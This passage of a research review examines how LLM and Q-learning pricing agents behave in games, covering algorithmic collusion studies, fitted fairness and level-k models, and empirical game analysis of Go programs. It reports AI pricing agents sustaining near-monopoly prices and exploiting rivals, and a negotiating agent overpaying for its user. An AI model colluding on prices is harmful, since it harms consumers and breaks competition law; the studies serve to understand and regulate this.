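These deployments differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues returned to the two-firm market of the earlier experiments and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. They scored prices from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. The raw-history agents scored between 0.92 and 1.01. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left the score about as high. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved it, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. The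 full set of changes, including updates only every 50 periods, reduced it to 0.13. The information the agents saw therefore affected prices much more than the form of their answers did, although runs varied too widely for exact estimates.

The agents' notes fit this finding. With raw histories and visible rival prices, 96 to 99% of the notes discussed the rival, such as how it might respond, compared with 3 to 6% with summaries and hidden prices. The notes may not show how the model chose a price, but here they changed along with the prices.

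Low prices can also be profitable for the seller that sets them. Against four standard algorithms, the summary agent earned 71 to 72% of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. The raw-history agent also did well against slow learners, but it earned only 29% in a single run against an algorithm that used the agent's price to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. A seller choosing between the two agents by profit might therefore pick either, depending on the competition.

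### Anchor and harvest

In one run of 300 periods, a raw-history agent faced a summary agent that updated every period and could also see its rival's prices. The raw-history agent charged the maximum of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise went one step lower, taking every customer. The summary agent earned 66% of the profit, and the raw-history agent never retaliated. Mixing the two kinds of agent did not produce prices halfway between their usual levels.

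In another run, the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, but it learned from its own sales that high prices worked whenever its rival's price was higher. The raw-history agent would price at the ceiling, lose customers to the summary agent just below it, briefly cut its price to win them back, and then return to the ceiling. Bichler and colleagues call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest". The lowest price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, and the summary agent earned 71% of the profit.

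Hiding the rival's prices thus lowered prices but did not make them competitive. However, each of these runs was done only once, and outcomes elsewhere varied a great deal. Three raw-history agents fell into repeated cycles, while four stayed at the ceiling from period 74 onwards. With another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the agents split the profit equally when reasoning was off, but a single agent took 96% when it was on.

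These cycles are a problem for models that predict a single steady price. An average of 0.26 could come from two sellers that hold their prices at 0.26, or from two that move between 0.36 and much lower prices. The two pairs would respond differently to a new competitor, and a model fitted to the average might describe a price the second pair seldom charges.

A cycle is compatible with game theory, because a strategy in a repeated game can specify different prices in different periods, and two such strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. To show that they do, researchers would have to calculate each agent's best reply to the other's strategy, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for Q-learners. Bichler and colleagues did not do this, so they write of "price-regime selection" and avoid calling the outcomes equilibria.

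### Does diversity lower prices?

Keppo and colleagues recommend using varied pricing algorithms to protect against collusion, while Lee finds that variety has no reliable effect. Much of this disagreement comes from their different baselines. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the markets in which its models compete only with copies of themselves. Keppo and colleagues compare their mixed pairs with two patient, fully informed sellers, the most collusive of the relevant pairs. Replacing a patient seller with a short-sighted one reduces the pair's overall patience as well as making it more diverse.

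Lee's comparison separates the effect of having less patience in the market from the effect of the difference between the sellers. Two patient DeepSeek agents charged 1.80 and two short-sighted ones charged 1.47, an average of 1.64. The mixed pair charged 1.62, so almost all of the fall from 1.80 came from having less patience in the market. For GPT-5-mini, the two matched pairs averaged 1.68 and the mixed pair charged 2.00, so by this measure the difference between the sellers raised prices.

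The same calculation isn't possible for unequal data, because Keppo and colleagues never hid rivals' prices from both sellers in the same market. Bichler and colleagues did, and prices fell a lot, which suggests that missing data can lower prices even when both sellers have the same data. The test of model size has a similar gap, because it didn't include a market with two of the smaller models.

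The studies also test different kinds of diversity, which need not have the same effect. Keppo and colleagues mostly gave copies of one model different goals or data, Lee gave different models the same goal and data, and Bichler and colleagues changed the deployment around one model. In Lee's market, replacing two of four DeepSeek firms with Gemini raised the collusion index from 0.24 to 0.73, while replacing two of four Claude firms with DeepSeek cut it from 0.79 to 0.33. A regulator that only encouraged shops to use different vendors could therefore raise or lower collusion.

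## Agents that share a network: fitting fairness and limited reasoning to their play

AI agents may depart from the Nash equilibrium because they give weight to what others earn, or because they think only a step or two ahead. Economists developed formulas for both possibilities to describe people in laboratory games, and researchers now fit these formulas to language models. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, fitted them to agents that share a network and to agents that compete on quantity.

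### Two games in which restraint pays

In the network game, each agent bids for part of a fixed capacity and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, agent 1's payoff is

2*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁.

In the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5, and each has 0.5 left after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but has 0.9 left. These bids are not an equilibrium, because an agent whose rival bids 0.1 does best by bidding about 0.35, which leaves it with about 1.21.

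Yao and colleagues describe the low bids as the best outcome for society, but they count only the bidders' payoffs. The agents divide the capacity equally whether they bid low or high, so they gain only by paying the network operator less. The operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2, and it might well consider the low bids collusion.

The other game is Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. Agent 1's payoff is *x*₁(*b* − *x*₁ − *x*₂), so each unit earns less as the total rises. With *b* = 15, each agent produces 5 units in equilibrium, but their combined payoff is highest when each produces 3.75. The table lists agent 1's payoff first.

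| | Agent 2 produces 3.75 | Agent 2 produces 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 produces 3.75 | 28.1, 28.1 | 23.4, 31.3 |
| Agent 1 produces 5 | 31.3, 23.4 | 25, 25 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if agents can choose only these two quantities. When they can choose any quantity, the best reply to 3.75 is 5.625, which earns 31.6. If the game repeats forever, the grim trigger strategy can sustain 3.75 as long as the discount factor is at least about 0.53.

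### What the prompts asked for

Yao and colleagues ran each agent as a separate session of Google's Gemini Pro. Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff moved to the Nash equilibrium. Those prompted to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their opening moves. When the prompt gave no time horizon, play was unstable.

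Agents in the network game cooperated when given a longer prompt. The prompt included an explanation that all bidders gain if they lower their bids by the same factor, and it set a "low-bid cooperation state" as the goal. It also included advice to bid well below the equilibrium as a signal, match low bids, and punish exploitation. With this prompt, two agents came close to the best joint payoffs in three successive ten-round runs.

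These runs show that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan without talking to each other. The prompt supplied both the goal and the strategy, so the runs are weak evidence that the agents tend to cooperate without being told to, although the paper's conclusion presents them as evidence of that tendency.

The written reasoning has the same ambiguity. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while the other bid 0.2, and it earned 0.57. It kept its bid at 0.1, hoping that the other agent would match it and "equalize our profits" at 0.90 each. If the other agent had bid 0.2 again, the first could have earned about 0.94 by bidding 0.43. Yao and colleagues see fairness as central to such reasoning. But the agent also calculated what it would gain later and referred to the prompt's advice, so a patient, self-interested player could have reasoned the same way.

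### Giving weight to the other agent's payoff

To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues replaced each agent's own payoff π with a broader one. For two agents it is

*V*₁ = π₁ + θπ₂ − (κ/2)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)².

The weight θ is how much agent 1 values agent 2's payoff relative to its own. When θ is 0, agent 1 ignores agent 2's payoff, and when θ is 1, it values both equally. Economists call payoffs with such a weight other-regarding. The weight κ penalises differences between the two agents' actions, which are only a rough stand-in for differences in their payoffs. In the quantity game, two agents with the same θ each settle on a quantity of 15/(3 + θ), which is 5 when θ is 0, about 4.3 when θ is 0.5, and 3.75 when θ is 1.

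The same formula can be run backwards to estimate θ from an agent's choices. If κ is 0 and agent 1 expects its rival to repeat its last quantity *x*₂, then

θ = (15 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)/*x*₂.

In one run, both agents began by producing 5. Agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, so agent 1's estimated weight was (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. Agent 1 then cut to 3.75, and agent 2 had followed by round five, when both had an estimated weight of 1.

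Yao and colleagues also proposed rules for how the weights change. The weight θ is proportional to the share of rounds remaining and falls sharply if the rival exceeds the cooperative quantity. The weight κ rises after such a deviation, falls when the rival makes amends, and drops to zero in the last round or when matching the rival becomes too costly.

These rules come from the agents' reasoning and from the same runs they are meant to explain, so the fit is an interpretation and has not yet predicted anything new. The fit is also loose. In a ten-round game, the rule caps θ at 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine, but the estimates from the agents' quantities were 1.0 and 0.6.

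Play at the end of the game is evidence against a lasting concern for the other agent. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round nine, and in the final round play returned to a self-interested best reply. An agent that valued its rival's payoff as much as its own would have had no reason to return to self-interested play. Claude Opus 4.6's frequent cooperation in the last round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma is better evidence of such concern.

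Larger groups also cooperated when each agent could see every other agent's quantity. When agents saw only market totals, they acted erratically, although the total is enough for an agent to calculate its own payoff. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness. A simpler explanation is that these agents did not know how many others there were, so they could not work out an equal share.

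### Limited reasoning and imperfect choice

Level-k models keep the payoffs as they are and limit the reasoning instead. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on:

*a*ₖ = best reply to *a*ₖ₋₁.

In the quantity game, suppose a level-0 agent produces 3.75. Level 1 produces (15 − 3.75)/2 = 5.625, level 2 about 4.69 and level 3 about 5.16, and higher levels approach the equilibrium of 5. Every level above 0 produces at least about 4.69, so limited reasoning of this kind can't explain why two agents would stay at 3.75.

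Quantal response models allow for mistakes. Players choose better actions more often, but not always. If *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff from action *a*, its probability is

*P*(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the best action becomes almost certain. Against a rival producing 3.75, an agent earns 31.25 by producing 5 and 28.125 by producing 3.75. If these are its only options and λ is 0.5, it chooses 5 about 83% of the time.

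To fit such a model, researchers record an agent's choices and find the parameter values that make those choices most probable. If the agent produced 5 in 24 of 30 trials, it chose the better action four times as often as the worse one, so the best-fitting λ is (ln 4)/3.125, or about 0.44. They should then test the fitted model on choices they did not use to fit it. λ also depends on the units of the payoffs, which matters for agents like those of Han and colleagues, whose behaviour changed when only the size of the payoffs changed.

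### Measuring how far a model thinks ahead

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines limited reasoning with imperfect choice, to avoid mistaking careless choices for shallow thinking. In its model, a player's reasoning level *k* is random, with an average of τ. The player expects its opponents to be a mixture of lower levels and chooses by the quantal response formula with λ = γ*k*, so a level-0 player chooses at random. τ measures depth of reasoning, and γ measures how precisely the player acts on it.

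They tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 trials per game, and fitted τ and γ separately for each game. The table shows the estimated depth τ for some of the models.

| Model | Competitive game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3B) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
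| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.37 |

The three reasoning models at the top led most games, but none led all of them. Size mattered less than one might expect. Granite, with 3 billion parameters, outscored the 405-billion-parameter Llama in all three of these games. Jia and colleagues also read the reasoning of the three leading models. GPT-o1 usually looked for the action with the best worst case, which suits competition but makes cooperation look risky. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that its opponent would pursue its own payoff and seldom considered that the opponent might be hostile. Longer reasoning was not associated with better choices and often consisted of repeated self-doubt.

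GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had a higher fitted depth when the prompt gave them a female persona, and Gemini 2.0 had a lower one when its persona had certain minority sexual orientations. The researchers tested hundreds of combinations of models and personas, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences. Since the payoffs stayed the same, any real differences would come from how the models were deployed rather than from the game.

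The prisoner's dilemma column is hard to interpret as depth of reasoning. Defection is always the best reply, so players at every level above 0 favour it, while level-0 players choose at random. The fitted model can therefore never predict cooperation in more than half of trials, and an agent that always cooperated on purpose would get the same τ as one that chose at random. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the prompt instructed the models to maximise their own number. That makes deliberate cooperation less likely, but GPT-o1's τ of 0.14 can't rule it out.

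Depth and precision are also hard to separate in this game, because the choices give only one frequency and the model has two parameters. An average depth of 0.92 with perfect precision fits defection in 80% of trials just as well as a depth of 3 with γ at about 0.4.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses games designed to avoid this problem, in which players at different levels choose different actions. In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. A player gets 24 extra points for requesting exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player requests 68 and a level-2 player requests 66.

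Researchers told four models how far an opponent reasons, from level 0 to level 9, and checked whether each model went exactly one step further. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the right action in 71 to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short. For comparison, people average just under two steps in the experiments that *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) used as a benchmark.

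The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. Accuracy was still 80 to 91% in the points game, but only 10 to 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. So a model that can reason ten steps deep may still misjudge its opponent's level.

### When learning leads to equilibrium

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves a convergence theorem whose central step is inferring another agent's strategy from its play. Each agent starts with a list of strategies the others might be using and a probability for each, which it updates as it observes play. Before acting, it draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and chooses a best reply to it. Kang considers this random draw a better description of language models than exact maximisation.

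With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, acting on a single draw lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the chance that two separate draws would differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, this limit is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The limit shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, falling to about 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

Kang proves that, for any margin however small, the agents' continuing play eventually comes within that margin of play in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The result requires several assumptions:

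- The game has no end, and everyone sees every action.
- The game is outside a class that includes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.
- Each agent's list is finite and contains the others' true strategies.
- Experience eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different reply from the true one.
- The agents carry out the plans they select.

Requiring the list to contain the true strategy is very demanding. The other agent is learning too, so its true strategy includes how it updates its beliefs and changes its plans. Kang correctly points out that this still counts as one fixed strategy, since it specifies an action after every history, but a short list of rules such as grim and tit for tat will not contain it. Zhang and Sarkar's results also suggest that current models can be poor at inferring how others reason, even from informative evidence.

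The theorem is consistent with cooperation in the quantity game, where patient agents can sustain either 3.75 or 5 each. Like the folk theorem, it doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, and it sets no limit on how long they will take.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a market with promotions. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per condition. One version of the agent chose its moves directly, with its usual reasoning turned off. A second predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a reply to it. A third inferred the opponent's strategy and simulated future play to choose among its own strategies.

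In rounds 190 to 200, all three versions almost always played actions consistent with some equilibrium. The only exception was the direct version, which scored 0% in a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. This test is easy to pass because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success in the prisoner's dilemma.

Kang then named a cooperative arrangement in the prompt and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. The version with simulated play kept to the arrangement in at least 99.5% of late rounds in every game, and the other two versions never did. When agents also had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the figures were 73 to 79% for the version with simulated play and at most 15% for the others. Planning ahead through simulated play clearly helped agents maintain an arrangement chosen for them. The experiment did not test whether they would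 find one themselves, or what the model would do with its ordinary reasoning switched on.

### Different motives can fit the same choices

A model that fits an agent's choices well may still be wrong about why the agent made them. Yao and colleagues provide an example. After the two agents in the quantity game had settled at 3.75, the researchers made one of them produce 5.625. The other responded with 5. Putting these quantities into the formula for *V* gives

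κ = 1 + 9θ.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit. Yao and colleagues chose θ = 0 and κ = 1, which describes an agent that has stopped caring about its rival's payoff and dislikes unequal quantities. The pair θ = −1/9 and κ = 0 also fits, and describes a spiteful agent that will give up a little profit to hurt its rival. A self-interested agent that punishes by returning to the equilibrium quantity would also produce 5.

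The fitted weights also depend on what an agent expected its rival to do. In the next round, the researchers cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues report θ = 1 and κ = 0, but those weights fit only if that agent expected its rival to go back to 3.75. If it expected 2.5 again, the formula gives 2θ + κ = 4, so θ, the weight on the rival's payoff, would be 2 if κ is 0.

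Predicting an agent's behaviour doesn't require knowing its motive as long as the new situation resembles the old one, because all the candidate explanations then predict the same choices. Their predictions differ when the situation changes. To distinguish between them, researchers could tell the agent exactly how much its rival will produce, in a round that it knows is the last. The table shows what each kind of agent would then choose.

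| Agent | Rival produces 5.625 | Rival produces 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 4.69 | 6.00 |
| Dislikes unequal quantities (θ = 0, κ = 1) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Spiteful (θ = −1/9, κ = 0) | 5.00 | 6.17 |
| Values both payoffs equally (θ = 1, κ = 0) | 1.88 | 4.50 |

The last round matters because a self-interested agent no longer gains by punishing anyone. The prompt should also leave out any advice to cooperate or punish, since an agent might follow it out of obedience. Some of the differences are small, so the test would need many trials. It would also miss any motive that depends on earlier rounds.

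### Can an agent with nothing at stake be a player?

A more basic objection is that AI agents have no payoffs to discover. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do*, argues that an agent has no preferences or reputation and bears none of the consequences of its mistakes. Strategic interaction depends on having something to lose, he writes: "Remove the stakes from one player and the game collapses." On this view, the real players are the people and companies that use agents. In one of his examples, a negotiating agent that was supposed to buy an iPhone for $500 agreed to pay $900, and its user bore the entire loss.

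The usual reply to the objection that AI agents have nothing to lose is that payoffs only summarise choices. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues had nothing to lose, yet they charged less when their discount factor was lower, as theory predicts. An agent's strategy can also matter when it serves nobody's interests. In another of Illingworth's examples, one algorithm priced a biology textbook at 1.27 times its competitor's price, while the competitor set its own at 0.998 times the first. Each full cycle raised the price by about 27%, until it passed $23 million. The two pricing rules fully explain that price, although no sensible profit motive would.

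The objection is still a good reason not to treat the user's losses as the agent's payoffs. Paying $900 was bad for the user, and the agent's choice shows that it was not acting to avoid this loss. Similarly, a fine that the owner pays will change the agent's behaviour only if the owner changes the agent or the fine becomes part of its instructions or training.

Payoffs can summarise an agent's choices only if those choices are reasonably consistent. Kang cites research from 2026 in which language models' decisions did not match the probabilities they had stated, and their choices between risky options varied greatly with the prompt. A payoff table fitted to such an agent under one prompt may not describe its choices under any other.

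## Go programs and pricing strategies: measuring the game by playing it

Researchers can also build a payoff table without working out what an agent wants or how far ahead it thinks. They have whole agents play one another many times and enter the average results in the table, which *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) calls an empirical game. The method suits games that are too large to write down. A complete strategy for Go specifies a move for every possible position, and there are far too many positions to list, but researchers can have two Go programs play a hundred games. In the empirical game, each whole program counts as one strategy, and a player chooses only which program to use.

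William Walsh and colleagues first argued for the method in 2002, after simulating pricing and bidding programs. Researchers now apply it to language models. In *CoopEval* (2026), each player picks a language model to play a social dilemma for it. *Game of Phones* (2026) builds its table from simulated conversations between a phone scammer and a "baiter" that keeps the scammer talking.

The table grows quickly with the number of players. Two players choosing from ten agents produce 55 distinct pairings, counting each agent against itself. Twenty interchangeable players choosing from the same ten agents produce about ten million combinations, so researchers have to estimate most of the table from a sample or treat groups of players as one.

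### Three agents and no best one

Suppose three agents have played one another many times, with these win rates for the agent on the left:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% |

Agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a pattern game theorists call non-transitive. A wins 60% of its games on average against the other two agents, while B and C each win 45%. A league table would therefore put A first, but a player who expects to meet A should choose C.

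The league table also depends on which other programs are in the tournament. With three copies of C, A's average drops to 50% and B's rises to 57.5%. B now leads, although none of the programs has changed. Elo ratings, which chess players use, have a similar problem. They give each player a single number, and the player with the higher number is always the predicted winner, so no set of ratings can represent a cycle.

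The table has an equilibrium in which each player picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Every agent wins exactly half its games against that mixture, so no player gains by choosing differently. Players pick C most often, even though it ties for last in the league table.

### The Go programs

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) looked for such cycles among Go programs. It used published results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and older programs, including Zen and Crazystone. The AlphaGo versions differed in which of three components they had: a policy network that suggests moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, and rollouts, which quickly play a position to the end of the game.

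The full version of AlphaGo won 95% of its games against the version without a value network and 99% against the version without rollouts. The version without a value network won 61% of its games against the version without rollouts. The full version did best against every opponent in this trio, so choosing it is a dominant strategy. Tuyls and colleagues found no cycles among the AlphaGo versions.

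Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle when they added the program Zen. AlphaGo with only a value network beat AlphaGo with only a policy network, which beat Zen, which beat the value-network version. The full AlphaGo beat all three, so the cycle would matter only to someone who couldn't use the full version. But a developer who tests each new version only against earlier ones could miss cycles like this. Tuyls and colleagues calculated the possible sampling error for two trios of AlphaGo versions but not for the trio with Zen, so the cycle is less certain than the full version's dominance.

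### Which agents persist

An equilibrium mixture need not be one that anybody reaches. Evolutionary models address this by assuming that users gradually abandon agents that do badly and copy those that do well. In the most common version, the replicator equation, the share *x*ᵢ of users with agent *i* changes at the rate

*x*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ − *f*),

where *f*ᵢ is agent *i*'s average result against the current population and *f* is the average result of all users.

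If A, B and C start with equal shares, A wins 56.7% of its games and B and C each win 46.7%, so A spreads. Once A is common, C does best. As C spreads, B does best, and then A recovers. The shares circle around the equilibrium mixture without settling on it. Tuyls and colleagues found the same kind of circling in the trio that included Zen.

It is hard to follow more than three or four agents in this way. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, simplified the process so that it works for many more. Imagine *m* users who all have the same agent, until one of them switches to another at random. Users then compare results in pairs and sometimes copy each other, and a number α sets how strongly they favour the better agent. Random switches are so rare that each newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. The probability that it takes over is

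(1 − exp(−α*d*)) / (1 − exp(−*m*α*d*)),

where *d* is the newcomer's payoff against the existing agent minus the existing agent's payoff against the newcomer. If *d* is 0, the probability is 1/*m*.

For example, when C arrives among 50 users of A, *d* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With α at 10, C replaces A 86% of the time, while B in C's place would have almost no chance. These probabilities describe how the population moves from one agent to another, and an agent's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. At that point only C replaces A, only B replaces C, and only A replaces B, so all three get the same score.

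| Agent | Average win rate against the others | Equilibrium share | α-Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 45% | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | 45% | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The average win rate is the right measure for a player who will meet each rival equally often. The equilibrium share is more useful against opponents who choose their agents carefully, and the α-Rank score describes a population in which players imitate one another.

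Among the seven AlphaGo versions, the full version got the entire score. Omidshafiei and colleagues also ranked 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, taken as it learned chess. The final snapshot came first with a score of 0.39, and the runner-up scored 0.22. A snapshot taken 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. Among ten agents that played simulated football, six had a positive score, and there were many cycles.

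The score's accuracy as a prediction depends on whether users imitate success. The Go, chess and football results rank agents but don't test whether real users switch in this way. The method is also sensitive to close contests. When α is high, winning 51% of games counts as much as winning 99%, so a small measurement error in one near-even pairing can reverse a takeover and change the whole ranking.

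### How accurate the table has to be

Equilibria are less fragile in one respect. Suppose every entry in the table is within ε of its true value. Let σ be an equilibrium of the table, and let one player consider switching to agent *s* while the others stay put. Write *û* for that player's payoff according to the table and *u* for its true payoff. Then

*u*(*s*) − *u*(σ) ≤ (*û*(*s*) + ε) − (*û*(σ) − ε) = *û*(*s*) − *û*(σ) + 2ε ≤ 2ε.

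If the payoffs in the table were exact, no player could gain by switching away from an equilibrium of the table. At worst, the table understates the payoff from switching by ε and overstates the payoff from staying by ε, so the true gain from switching among these agents is at most 2ε. This bound also holds for mixtures, because an average of errors no larger than ε is itself no larger than ε.

This limits what a player can gain by switching strategies, but the table's equilibrium may still be very different from the true one. Suppose C's true win rate against A is 49%, not the measured 60%. A then beats both rivals, so everybody uses A in the only true equilibrium, whereas the table's equilibrium gives A a share of one third. But a player facing that mixture would raise its win rate by only 5.5 percentage points by switching to A.

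Wellman and colleagues give a formula for the number of games that guarantees a given ε. Each entry needs at least

*c*² ln(2*K*/*p*) / (2ε²)

games, where *c* is the range of possible payoffs, *K* is the number of entries to estimate, and *p* is the accepted risk that any of them is off by more than ε. The table shows the result for games that end in a win or a loss, with a risk of 5%.

| ε | Games per pairing, 3 agents | Games per pairing, 10 agents |
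|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 107 | 167 |
| 0.10 | 240 | 375 |
| 0.05 | 958 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 23,938 | 37,478 |

Halving ε quadruples the number of games needed. Adding agents only slightly raises the number of games needed per pairing, but ten agents form 45 pairings, compared with three pairings for three agents.

The guarantees for published tables can be weak. For one trio of AlphaGo versions, Tuyls and colleagues had between 63 and 133 games per pairing, which let them say with 78% confidence that ε was below 0.15. At that bound, no player could raise its win rate by more than 30 percentage points by switching away from the strongest of the three. In a simplified poker game with payoffs from −13 to 13, they had 100 samples per entry and would have needed 886,000 to get ε down to 0.05 with 95% confidence.

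These formulas give worst-case bounds, so the actual errors are usually much smaller. In an auction example from Wellman and colleagues, with 20 samples per entry, even a sharper formula that also uses how much the payoffs vary guaranteed only that ε was below about 5.6. The true deviation gain was 0.01. The bootstrap is a more informative check. It builds many new tables by redrawing at random from the recorded results, then recalculates the deviation gain in each. The recalculated gains averaged 0.24 in the auction.

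### Choosing a pricing agent

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, used an empirical game to test whether self-interested sellers would choose pricing software that colludes. Earlier experiments with Q-learning had mostly studied agents that trained together. A shop's agent will usually face one it didn't train with, and Luo and colleagues found that most pairs of separately trained agents earned less than the competitive profit if neither kept learning.

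Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in the two-firm market of the earlier sections and sorted them into three types. Less colluding policies colluded little with their training partner. Colluding policies did well with their partner, but a rival that knew them could exploit them. Robust colluders did well against both their partner and such a rival. The researchers also included policies with random starting values. A strategy in their game combines one of these types of policy with a learning rate, which sets how fast the agent adapts after deployment. They tested ten such strategies over 10,000 periods, or about three months if a shop changes its prices every 15 minutes.

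The table shows the average profit of the strategy on the left for four of the ten. The competitive profit is about 0.22 and the monopoly profit 0.34.

| | Against random start, fast | Against less colluding, fast | Against colluding, fast | Against robust, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, fast | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Less colluding, fast | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Colluding, fast | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
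| Robust, slow | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Two random starters do well together, but a seller facing one can earn more by switching to a fast colluder. Two fast colluders are in equilibrium. Luo and colleagues report a collusion index of about 0.7 for them, measured over 100 periods at a time. The profits in the table imply only about 0.5, apparently because they include the early periods when the agents were still adapting. There is also a mixed equilibrium, split about evenly between fast colluders and robust ones, with a reported index of about 0.5. Collusion can therefore survive even when each seller chooses its own software.

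The margins are very small, however. Against the mixed equilibrium, a fast learner of the less colluding type earns only 0.001 less than the equilibrium strategies, about 1% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. When Luo and colleagues tried a finer range of learning rates, the fast colluders dropped out of the mixed equilibrium and only robust ones remained. The index was still around 0.4, so the choice of learning rates affected the level of collusion less than it affected which type of agent sellers would pick.

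Luo and colleagues then changed the conditions. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from their rounded profits in each mixed equilibrium, averaged over the whole run.

| Setting | What sellers choose | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, both costs 1 | Fast colluders and robust colluders | 0.35 |
| 3,000 periods | Mostly slow robust colluders | 0.2 |
| Both costs 0.8 | Mostly robust and less colluding types | 0.2 |
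| Costs of 1 and 0.8 | Higher-cost seller mostly robust, lower-cost seller less colluding | 0.3 |
| Pessimistic starting values also allowed | Robust colluders with pessimistic values | 0.2 |

An agent with less time has less chance to recover from being exploited, so sellers prefer one that is robust from the start. Pessimistic starting values work in a similar way, because an agent that expects little from collusion has less reason to adapt towards it.

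Calvano and colleagues had found strong collusion between sellers with even more unequal costs, but both of their sellers used the same settings. When sellers can choose their settings, the one with lower costs does better with a more competitive agent. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists in this case. That conclusion seems too strong, because both sellers in their table still earn more than they would under competition. The higher-cost seller earns about 0.19 instead of 0.17, and the lower-cost seller earns about 0.36 instead of 0.31.

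### The same game with language models

Luo and colleagues also built a table for six agents that all used GPT-5-mini but had different histories and advice in their prompts. They ran each pairing 40 times for 50 periods, with only four possible prices. Three of the agents show the main result. The "plain" agent had no earlier history and no strategic advice. The "history" agent saw a record of play against a robustly colluding Q-learner. The "adaptive" agent saw a record of play against tit for tat, and advice to predict the other seller's strategy and choose a good reply.

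| | Against plain | Against history | Against adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| History | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Adaptive | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

If one seller uses the history agent and the other the adaptive one, each earns 0.31, about three quarters of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. Neither can do better by switching to any of the other five agents, so this is an equilibrium. The adaptive agent could even restore high prices after a long period of competitive pricing by repeatedly trying the higher price.

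The measured profits are also consistent with competition. Two plain agents earn 0.23 each, and to two decimal places no other agent in the table earns more against a plain one. Two sellers who start with plain agents would therefore have almost no reason to switch, and the table doesn't determine whether real sellers would compete or collude. The agents that colluded had also seen records of successful collusion, so the experiment provides little evidence that sellers would collude without them.

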